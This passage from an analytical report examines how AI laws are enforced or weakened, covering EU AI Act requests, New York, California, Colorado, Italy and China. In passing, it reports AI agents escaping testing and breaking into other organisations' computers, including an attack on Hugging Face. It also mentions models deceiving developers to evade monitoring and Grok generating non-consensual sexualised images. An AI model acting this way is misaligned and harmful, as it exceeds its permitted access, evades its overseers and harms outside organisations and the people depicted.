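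Accounts also differ on whether the companies had to reply. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but adds that a company need not answer a "simple" request about an AI system. According to Mätzler, the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". However, they concerned general-purpose models, and a separate provision for those, Article 91 of the Act, requires the provider to supply the information. Euractiv reports that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The Commission would therefore have had to ask twice before fining a company for not replying, but a false or misleading answer could bring a fine more directly.

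(Sources disagree about the size of that fine as well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum for ignoring a request at 1% of turnover. Mondaq puts it at 3%, which matches Article 101 of the Act.)

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists in November that every company had answered the safety questions and that her staff were analysing the replies (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). This is a modest success for the law, because answering a letter takes a company far less effort than changing a product.

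#### The hacking incidents

Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted that the European Commission had only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information and had found no breach. Several outlets overstated this in October when they reported that the EU was investigating the two companies because their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The topics reported in October match those of the August letters, so some of the coverage may have described the same requests.

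On 6 November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which ones had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed afterwards. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the reports did not give her a full picture. She had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)), which would limit how much a duty to report can reveal.

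It is also unclear whether the Act covered the incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers conclude that it did not apply to models under test. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules, which do not apply during testing, begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

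The attack in July provides little evidence about how companies behave under an enforced duty to isolate a model. If the lawyers are right, no EU rule required OpenAI to keep its test models isolated. If the official is right, a rule did apply, but no one could enforce it until several weeks after the attack.

#### Who does the checking

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a different count, with 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff working on AI safety, and the Commission has been recruiting more. A few dozen people can read replies and ask follow-up questions, but they would find it much harder to repeat the tests of every large developer.

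For now, EU regulators mostly rely on what the companies tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The maximum fine is large, but the probability of detecting a breach may be small, which would reduce the expected penalty. By late November the Commission was still gathering information and had not announced a fine against any model provider.

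### What the EU prohibits outright

The Act has also banned some uses of AI since 2 February 2025, including social scoring, collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet, and, with some exceptions, reading people's emotions at work or in education. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)). An amendment in July 2026 added another ban and postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

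The new ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It prohibits the sale or use in the EU of AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, including "nudification" apps, and of systems that generate child sexual abuse material. That day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading (The Brussels Times (2026)). It asked under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft, open for comments until January 2027.

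A few days is too short a time to tell whether a new ban works. Enforcement will depend partly on national authorities, and many governments have been slow to set them up. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025 (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

In January 2026, regulators in several countries intervened after xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women. The social network X, where many people used Grok, said it would stop all users from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It also said it would block users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal. The second measure varies with each country's law, as one would expect if legal duties matter. But when Reuters reporters tested Grok a few weeks later,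 it still produced sexualised pictures in most of their attempts despite X's announcement, even after the reporters said that the person had not consented.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's binding AI rule is older than the EU's. Since July 2023, employers there that use an automated tool to screen job applicants, or employees for promotion, have had to hire an independent auditor to test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

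The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a very low one has still complied and can keep using the tool, although it may then face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

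The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit may have no such tool, may use one but give more weight to a manager's opinion, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. The law also gives a cautious employer a reason not to publish an audit, since a low ratio could help someone sue.

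The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported in an audit that the city department that enforces the law had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, and that the city's telephone helpline had misdirected most of the auditors' test calls. The department checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

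The penalty is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of using an unaudited tool counts separately. A company that ignored the law for a year could owe about $546,000 for one tool, far more than an audit costs. But if the chance of being caught and fined is one in 1,000, the expected penalty is only about $550. Employers had little reason to obey, even though the law was binding and the maximum penalty looked adequate.

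New York's result is poor evidence that commercial pressure defeats enforced rules, because the city barely enforced this one. It does show that passing a law is not enough to produce even formal compliance. Nobody has established whether the law reduced discrimination.

### California's safety plans

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced models since 1 January 2026. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish and follow a safety framework. It must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state's emergency office about any critical safety incident within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

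The large developers already had safety frameworks, and Anthropic published a version for SB 53 in December 2025. The law's larger effect is that a company now breaks the law if it breaks its own published framework, whereas previously it risked only its reputation.

The Midas Project, which had criticised companies over their Seoul promises, soon alleged such a breach. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards in case such a model acted against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and was meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The attorney general's office would not confirm or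 deny that it was investigating.

The dispute exposes a weakness in the law. Companies must follow whatever plan they write, so a vague plan carries less legal risk than precise promises. A company can also change its plan if it publishes the new version and explains why. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. For a developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, a $1 million penalty is far too small to outweigh the profit from releasing an important model on time.

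The duty to report incidents is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developers to escape monitoring also triggers the duty, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under that law. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well companies comply, because the reports are confidential and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Virkkunen said in November that several American states were investigating the incidents.

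### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy got quicker results. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority announced an order that OpenAI stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for collecting the data to train its models, gave people too little information and did not check users' ages. It relied on the EU's general privacy law because the AI Act did not yet exist. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately.

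The authority then listed the changes OpenAI had to make, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had published more information about its use of personal data and added a form that let Europeans object to having their data used to train its models. New Italian users had to give their date of birth, and existing ones had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. In the same week, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training.

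OpenAI changed its behaviour within a month, but it is less clear that the changes reduced harm. A child can enter a false date of birth, and the changes did not remove anyone's data from models that OpenAI had already trained.

The fine had much less effect than the order. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy over the relevant period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. OpenAI had made its main changes three years earlier to get back into the market, so the annulment could not undo the order's effect. This fits the earlier comparison between capped fines and withdrawal orders.

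The episode also gives some support to the usefulness argument. In a working paper on the ban, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians used tools that hide a user's location more often, evidently because many wanted ChatGPT enough to get around the block. But OpenAI itself obeyed the ban, and it changed its service instead of leaving Italy.

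### China's registration and labelling rules

China requires companies to get approval before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under rules that took effect on 15 August 2023, they must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Baidu had shown its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, after the authorities approved it. Several rivals did the same at about that time. By the end of 2024, companies had registered 302 services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

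Registration affects what the models do as well as when companies release them. Under a technical standard of February 2024, a company should prepare a test of at least 500 questions that its model ought to refuse, many of them political. The model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also refuse no more than 5% of another set of questions that it ought to answer, so a company cannot pass by making a model that refuses everything. Chinese chatbots do avoid forbidden subjects. DeepSeek's, for example, will not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

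So competing companies delayed valuable products and made them less able to discuss politics because a government told them to. This is better evidence that enforcement works than anything in New York or California, but conditions in China were unusually favourable to enforcement. Every domestic rival needed the same approval, and ChatGPT was not officially available there, so a company that waited lost few customers to rivals that didn't. Refusing to talk about politics also drives away few customers, since most want help with work or study.

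Chinese companies' compliance is not evidence that people are better off, either. The rules are meant partly to protect the government from criticism, and doing so can harm the public.

Since September 2025 Chinese companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with one mark that people can see and another hidden in the file. Social media platforms must check for the hidden mark and warn users about content that seems AI-generated. In February 2026 the regulator said it had punished 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These figures show that the authorities enforce the rule and that many people had broken it, but not how much unlabelled material remains or whether labels prevent people from being deceived.

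The EU has required similar hidden marks since August 2026, although older systems had until 2 December to comply. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed a code on labelling by mid-August. Many large developers already marked their images under the White House commitments of 2023, so their compliance will be weak evidence of the law's effect.

### Disclosure duties and limits on capability

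Most of these rules require companies to disclose or test something. The eighth commitment in the Code of Practice is typical, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains it in detail. A provider must assign people to oversee, own and monitor risk and to check that the arrangements work, and must give them enough money, information and computing power. This may well make a company more careful, but it does not stop the company from selling any particular model.

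A limit on capability forbids a company from offering something that customers would pay for. The table shows how close each rule comes to such a limit.

| Rule | What a company has to do | Can it still sell the same product? |
|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary | Publish an outline of its training data | Yes |
| New York City's hiring law | Publish a yearly bias audit | Yes, whatever the audit finds |
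| SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Yes, unless its own plan forbids it |
| Italy's order of 2023 | Stop processing Italians' data until it met certain conditions | Yes, after some changes |
| China's registration rules | Pass an assessment before launch | Only if the model avoids forbidden subjects |
| EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery | Keep such systems off the market | No |

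Legislators have good reasons to start with disclosure. Regulators know much less about a new model than its developer does, so they need information before they can decide what to forbid. A badly chosen limit could block useful products, while an unnecessary report only wastes some time. Companies also resist disclosure duties less, because these duties don't restrict their main source of income.

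For the same reason, obedience to disclosure duties reveals little about what companies would do under a costly prohibition. Suppose the chance that companies comply with a cheap, enforced disclosure duty is 0.90 if usefulness defeats every restriction, and 0.95 if it defeats only restraints that a developer can drop alone. Someone who gave the first hypothesis a 30% probability should lower it only to about 29% after seeing them comply. (As before, these numbers are only illustrative.)

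Disclosure can still help regulators move to stricter rules. Those who have read companies' test results and incident reports can more easily justify a limit and notice a breach. The AI Act already lets the Commission restrict a model if the provider does not deal with a serious risk. Signatories of the Code have also promised not to go ahead with a model whose systemic risks they judge unacceptable. Each company sets its own threshold, as it did under the similar promise made in Seoul, but a regulator can now examine its reasoning.

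The few capability limits that governments have imposed so far mostly forbid things that earn large developers little money, such as fake nude pictures and political argument in China. The export controls that took Anthropic's best models offline in June 2026 were far more expensive, but lasted only two weeks. No government has yet tried a multi-year ban on companies selling their most capable agents, which would test the usefulness argument properly.

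## How commercial and political pressure changes AI laws

Companies can defeat a law without breaking it by persuading legislators to weaken the bill before it passes, postpone the date it begins to apply, or repeal it afterward. A government can also underfund the regulator, and a higher authority can override a state's law. Compliance records don't show any of this, because a company cannot break a duty that legislators have removed. By December 2026 the best-known AI laws in Europe and the United States had lost many of their most demanding duties, although legislators had not abolished any of these laws without a replacement.

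### Why a law takes longer to undo than a precaution

OpenAI connected ChatGPT to the web when its own managers decided to. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause by publishing a new version of its policy. The EU needed about eight months to postpone part of its AI Act, even though its institutions were in a hurry.

The European Commission proposed the change, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, reached a deal on 7 May 2026, Reuters reported. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the postponed duties was due to begin.

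Each approval the proposal needed gave opponents a chance to stop or change it, and they did change it. Private precautions don't have this protection. But a slow procedure protects the status quo, so it also makes new restrictions hard to pass. For example, a governor can veto a bill that the legislature has passed.

A law's supporters also have to keep winning. If opponents had a 15% chance each year of gutting a law, it would have a 44% chance of lasting five years and a 20% chance of lasting ten. (The 15% is only illustrative, and the calculation ignores the possibility that legislators later restore what they cut.)

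### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's "high-risk" duties cover AI used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit, education and policing, and AI that performs safety functions in products such as lifts and medical devices. Providers must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The Omnibus delayed the duties for sensitive uses by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

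The preamble to the European Union's Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives two main reasons. The technical standards that show companies how to comply were late, and member states were late in setting up the national authorities that would supervise companies. Both problems were real, and most member states had missed the deadline for naming a contact point. Companies forced to comply without standards might have spent a lot of money on the wrong measures.

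But governments had caused part of the delay by setting up their authorities late. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by a European digital rights network and eight other organisations, argues that the EU should have responded with guidance and resources instead of reopening the law. It warns that if powerful companies can get safeguards changed before they take effect, implementation becomes "a de facto second legislative arena".

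The critics also objected to the procedure. The European Commission did no impact assessment for its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), on the grounds that the changes were technical. It had held several public consultations, but ECNL, a centre for nonprofit law, complains in *AI Omnibus* that the Commission had not even established the advisory forum that the AI Act provides for. The Commission estimated that the changes would save between €297 million and €433 million. That is small across the whole EU, so paperwork savings alone hardly explain the urgency.

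AI's usefulness was only one source of pressure. The Council's statement on the final vote, republished by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the Omnibus as part of a wider campaign to make Europe more competitive. By then the Commission had proposed ten omnibus packages, on subjects including farming, chemicals and defence. AI rules might have faced some cuts even if AI had been an ordinary industry.

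#### Changes that will outlast the delay

Some of the changes are permanent. A company that puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. EDRi points out that the exemption rewards companies for launching before the deadline. The benefit may be short-lived for software that changes every few months, but a company could sell a stable product this way for years.

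The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. The definition now leaves out AI meant only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or user assistance, unless its failure would endanger people. EDRi fears that companies will describe risky systems, such as those that set the pace of factory work, as efficiency tools.

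EU lawmakers removed machinery entirely from the Act's main high-risk regime after heavy pressure from industry and the German government, according to EDRi. The Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028, so the exemption's effect will depend on how strict those requirements are.

Companies' duty to train employees who work with AI is now weaker. They no longer have to ensure that these employees understand AI well enough, but only to take measures to support that understanding.

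#### What Parliament and the Council put back

Under the AI Act, a provider can decide that its system is not high-risk, even in a sensitive area, if the system does only a narrow or preparatory task. The provider must then register the system in a public database. The Commission proposed deleting this requirement. Outsiders, and often regulators, would then not have known which companies had exempted themselves. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but shortened the public entry, which no longer has to include the provider's reasons or the countries where the system is on sale.

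EU legislators also gave providers of existing systems a shorter extension for marking AI-generated content than the Commission had wanted, according to the law firm Matheson's summary, *EU Legislators Reach Agreement on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation*. They set fixed start dates for the duties on high-risk systems, whereas the Commission had tied the start to the availability of standards. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, though nothing prevents the EU from passing one.

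The Omnibus made other parts of the law stricter. Its bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material cover tools made for that purpose. They also cover general image generators if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images with them and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* accepts that these harms are severe but warns that a headline ban should not distract from the delays and loopholes in the same deal.

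The AI Office also gained inspection powers and sole responsibility for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. The Commission estimated that its new tasks would require 53 full-time staff, only 15 of whom it could move from other work. If the EU does not fund the other 38, the Office will be much less able to use its new powers.

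The duties on general-purpose models stayed in place, so the companies with the most valuable AI, such as OpenAI and Google, got little relief from the rules written specifically for them. They also now face a stronger regulator. Much of the relief went to manufacturers and to companies that sell or use AI for tasks such as hiring. If the technology's value alone decided which rules survive, the duties on the most advanced models should have been among the first to go. However, those duties mostly require disclosure and testing, so companies had less reason to fight them.

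### California and New York

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut down models under their control. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and allowed the attorney general to sue a developer whose model caused such harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

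Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. In *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, Brice (2024) described an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry before the veto. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

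Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, so his objection to size thresholds cannot fully explain why he vetoed the first bill but signed this one. SB 53 required much less. It kept the published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Lobbying was not the only influence, because Newsom had also asked experts for advice after the veto, and their report favoured transparency.

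New York's RAISE Act lost similar provisions after the legislature had passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it later, as New York governors often do. The version that passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed that prohibition, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the act close to SB 53.

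Parts of the act remained stricter than California's law. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a dedicated state office is to oversee them. As of December 2026, the act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado is the clearest American case of legislators removing a demanding duty before it took effect. In May 2024 it became the first state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent their systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it but expressed reservations.

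Colorado's AI law was due to take effect in February 2026. Technology companies warned that it would drive businesses out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Attempts to rewrite the law failed in 2025, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a report by the privacy group EPIC, so legislators postponed it until 30 June 2026. xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged it in court.

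On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI law. The new law removes the duty to prevent discrimination and covers only technology used in "consequential decisions", according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. The new law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

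A company that would have had to fix a biased hiring system under the first law may now only have to tell applicants about the system and let a person review the decision. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but it generally relies on someone noticing the harm and complaining. This weakening of the law is close to what the usefulness argument predicts, but it took two years, a failed rewrite, a postponement and a federal lawsuit, and Colorado still ended up with a law.

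### Federal attempts to override the states

A company that dislikes several states' AI laws can try to get Congress to override them all at once. In 2025 supporters of this approach put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

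President Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Alan Butler, the head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)).

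An administration can influence states even without such a power. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee had passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its author, Republican Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). He plans to reintroduce the bill.

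In Congress, proposals to override state law have become narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers regarding risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, so that the act would override only weaker ones. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

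The Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, which made a floor more likely. In early December 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described a debate in which industry, a privacy group and Fiefia all wanted more oversight of AI but disagreed about who should provide it. The industry's representative argued that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies. That is a reasonable argument for a single standard, but how strict the standard should be is a separate question.

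### New laws and the effect of incidents

Some states added AI requirements in 2026. Illinois adopted SB 315, which requires audits of AI developers. California had included audits in SB 1047 but dropped them from SB 53. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 proposed letting state-approved independent organisations certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection from lawsuits over harm. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and standards for their conduct. Better auditors would make other laws easier to enforce, but neither bill would itself ban the sale of dangerous models. SB 813 could even weaken the pressure on developers if certification were too easy to get.

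After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Representative Greg Casar called for compulsory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents, according to Kahn and Forlini. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face joined his call at the time. Hugging Face's chief executive drew the opposite lesson, arguing that defenders need open models without restrictions because guardrails had hampered his company's response.

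By November the demands had influenced proposals but had not produced a federal law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan's revised bill would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. More than two dozen House members had joined a new caucus on AI safety. In an NBC exit poll, over half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. But voters may have been thinking about electricity bills as much as about rogue AI agents, and Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft before the attack.

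AI companies paused some training within weeks, sooner than a law could pass, but they could resume whenever they chose. A law is harder to drop than a voluntary pause once the public loses interest.

The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images shows how quickly an incident can lead to a law. Grok produced sexualised pictures in January 2026, negotiators agreed on the ban in May, and it took effect in December. Legislators could add the ban to the Omnibus, which was already going through Parliament, instead of starting a new law, and few respectable companies wanted to defend the product.

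The same Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, and the Hugging Face attack came too late to affect it. Incidents therefore do not reliably strengthen AI law as a whole. They seem to help most when the harm is easy to see, the remedy puts little revenue at risk and a suitable bill is already under discussion. The main advantage of law over private restraint is that a rule can outlast the alarm that produced it.

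### What survived and what legislators cut

| Law | Cut, narrowed or postponed | Kept or added | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties postponed; narrower coverage of products; softer training duty | Duties on general-purpose models; earlier bans; assessments of effects on fundamental rights; two new bans | In force, with high-risk duties due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
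| California's SB 1047, then SB 53 | Shutdown requirement; outside audits; ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Safety plans; incident reports; protection for whistleblowers | SB 1047 vetoed; SB 53 in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models; most of the maximum fine | Safety plans; 72-hour incident reports; a state office | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
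| Colorado's AI Act | Duty to prevent discrimination; broad risk-management duties | Notice; record-keeping; human review | Replacement due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

Legislators mostly cut duties that could have forced a company to change a product or keep it off the market, and mostly kept duties to record, report or disclose information. The EU's new bans are an exception, but they forbid a product that earns large developers little.

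Legislators in California, New York and Colorado mostly replaced demanding duties with disclosure requirements. They may have done so partly because the duties were often vague, and a company could not easily know in advance what counted as an unreasonable risk or as reasonable care to prevent discrimination. But legislators who cared only about clarity could have made the duties precise, so the switch to disclosure suggests that the cost to companies mattered too.

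This record is better evidence for the usefulness argument than the abandonment of isolation is, because it concerns law. Suppose the chance of seeing such cuts was 0.90 if usefulness defeats every restriction, and 0.60 if it defeats only restraints that a developer can drop alone. The second figure is high because companies lobby against expensive rules whether or not they usually win. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that usefulness defeats every restriction would raise it to about 39% after seeing the cuts, but only to 31% after seeing the end of isolation. The survival of the disclosure duties does little to lower the 39% figure, since companies can afford them under either hypothesis.

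The cuts also came before the demanding duties had applied to anyone, so companies were objecting to costs they predicted, and legislators had no record of benefits to point to. Nobody yet knows whether a demanding AI law is easier to protect once companies have paid to comply and the public has come to expect it.

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, due to take effect in December 2027, will provide a test. If the standards are ready and the EU postpones the duties again, it will not be able to use the official reasons for the first delay, and commercial pressure will be the more likely explanation. If the duties take effect on time and companies withdraw or repair products because of them, a costly AI rule will have taken effect despite at least one serious attempt to weaken it.

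## National borders and the reach of AI restrictions

Even an AI law that survives lobbying applies only as far as a government can enforce it, and many developers are in other countries. A government can still influence foreign developers by setting conditions for selling AI to its residents or using AI output in its territory, and by restricting the chips and data centres they depend on. A developer that can do without that market and those resources can ignore the law.

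### How the EU AI Act applies to foreign companies

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act covers any company that offers an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. National Law Review explains that the Act also covers foreign companies if people use their systems' output in the EU. A recruitment firm in Texas that uses AI to rank applicants for a job in Paris could fall under the Act even if it has no office and sells no software in Europe.

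The rule about output applies to AI systems, such as the firm's ranking tool. The developer of a general-purpose model has duties under the Act only once it puts the model on the EU market, when it must usually also appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact. The EU mostly can't regulate what the developer does in its own country before then. 高 reports that after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

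The EU's strongest sanction against a foreign company is to shut it out of the European market. European authorities cannot easily seize property in California, but they can order a company to stop selling in 27 countries. If the company has no property in Europe, the most it can lose there is the profit it expects to make from European customers, so a company without such customers has little reason to fear the sanction. For OpenAI this profit is a lot of money, which probably helps to explain why the developers answered the Commission's safety questions in 2026.

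### Complying, adapting, withholding and moving

A company that wants to stay in a regulated market can apply the rule to its product worldwide or build a separate version for that market. Suppose it makes €3 billion a year in profit in the EU, and complying with a new rule would cost €1 billion a year in the EU alone or €2.5 billion worldwide. If maintaining a separate European version costs another €0.5 billion a year, the company should build one, since the total is €1.5 billion. If the separate version costs another €1.8 billion, the total is €2.8 billion, and applying the rule worldwide is cheaper. If both options cost more than €3 billion, the company should leave the EU.

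The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread when companies find it cheaper to follow them worldwide than to run two versions of a product. Rules about how developers train a model are more likely to spread this way than rules about what a finished product does. Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies would do it twice, but they can easily switch off a feature for users in one region.

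Apple has tried all these responses to EU laws on chargers and competition. In 2023 it put a standard USB-C socket on new iPhones worldwide, more than a year before the EU began requiring one. In 2024 it allowed rival app stores on iPhones, at first only in the EU. That June it said it would withhold several features from the EU, including its AI tools, Apple Intelligence. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to let rivals' products work with theirs. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones. Another withheld feature, which shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac, was still unavailable there in September 2025.

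Meta held back AI products too. In June 2024 it postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts. It launched a limited version there in March 2025. In July 2024 it said it would not release its next models in the EU if they could process images as well as text, because European regulation was too unpredictable.

Companies have a reason to exaggerate how much a law forces them to do, since disappointed customers may press for weaker rules. But Apple and Meta gave up some European business, at least for a time, instead of releasing the products and risking a penalty. Apple also sold the same phones to similar customers in Europe and America, and opened them to rival app stores where the law required it. Commercial pressure alone does not explain why Apple treated the two markets differently.

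A company that moves abroad must still follow a country's rules about what it sells there, but moving can help it avoid rules about where it may develop AI or obtain equipment. This is a form of jurisdictional arbitrage, the practice of moving an activity, or offering it from elsewhere, to avoid one country's rules. In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who had flown to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data in their suitcases. They planned to train AI models there on rented servers containing Nvidia chips, which American law made hard to obtain in China.

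### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

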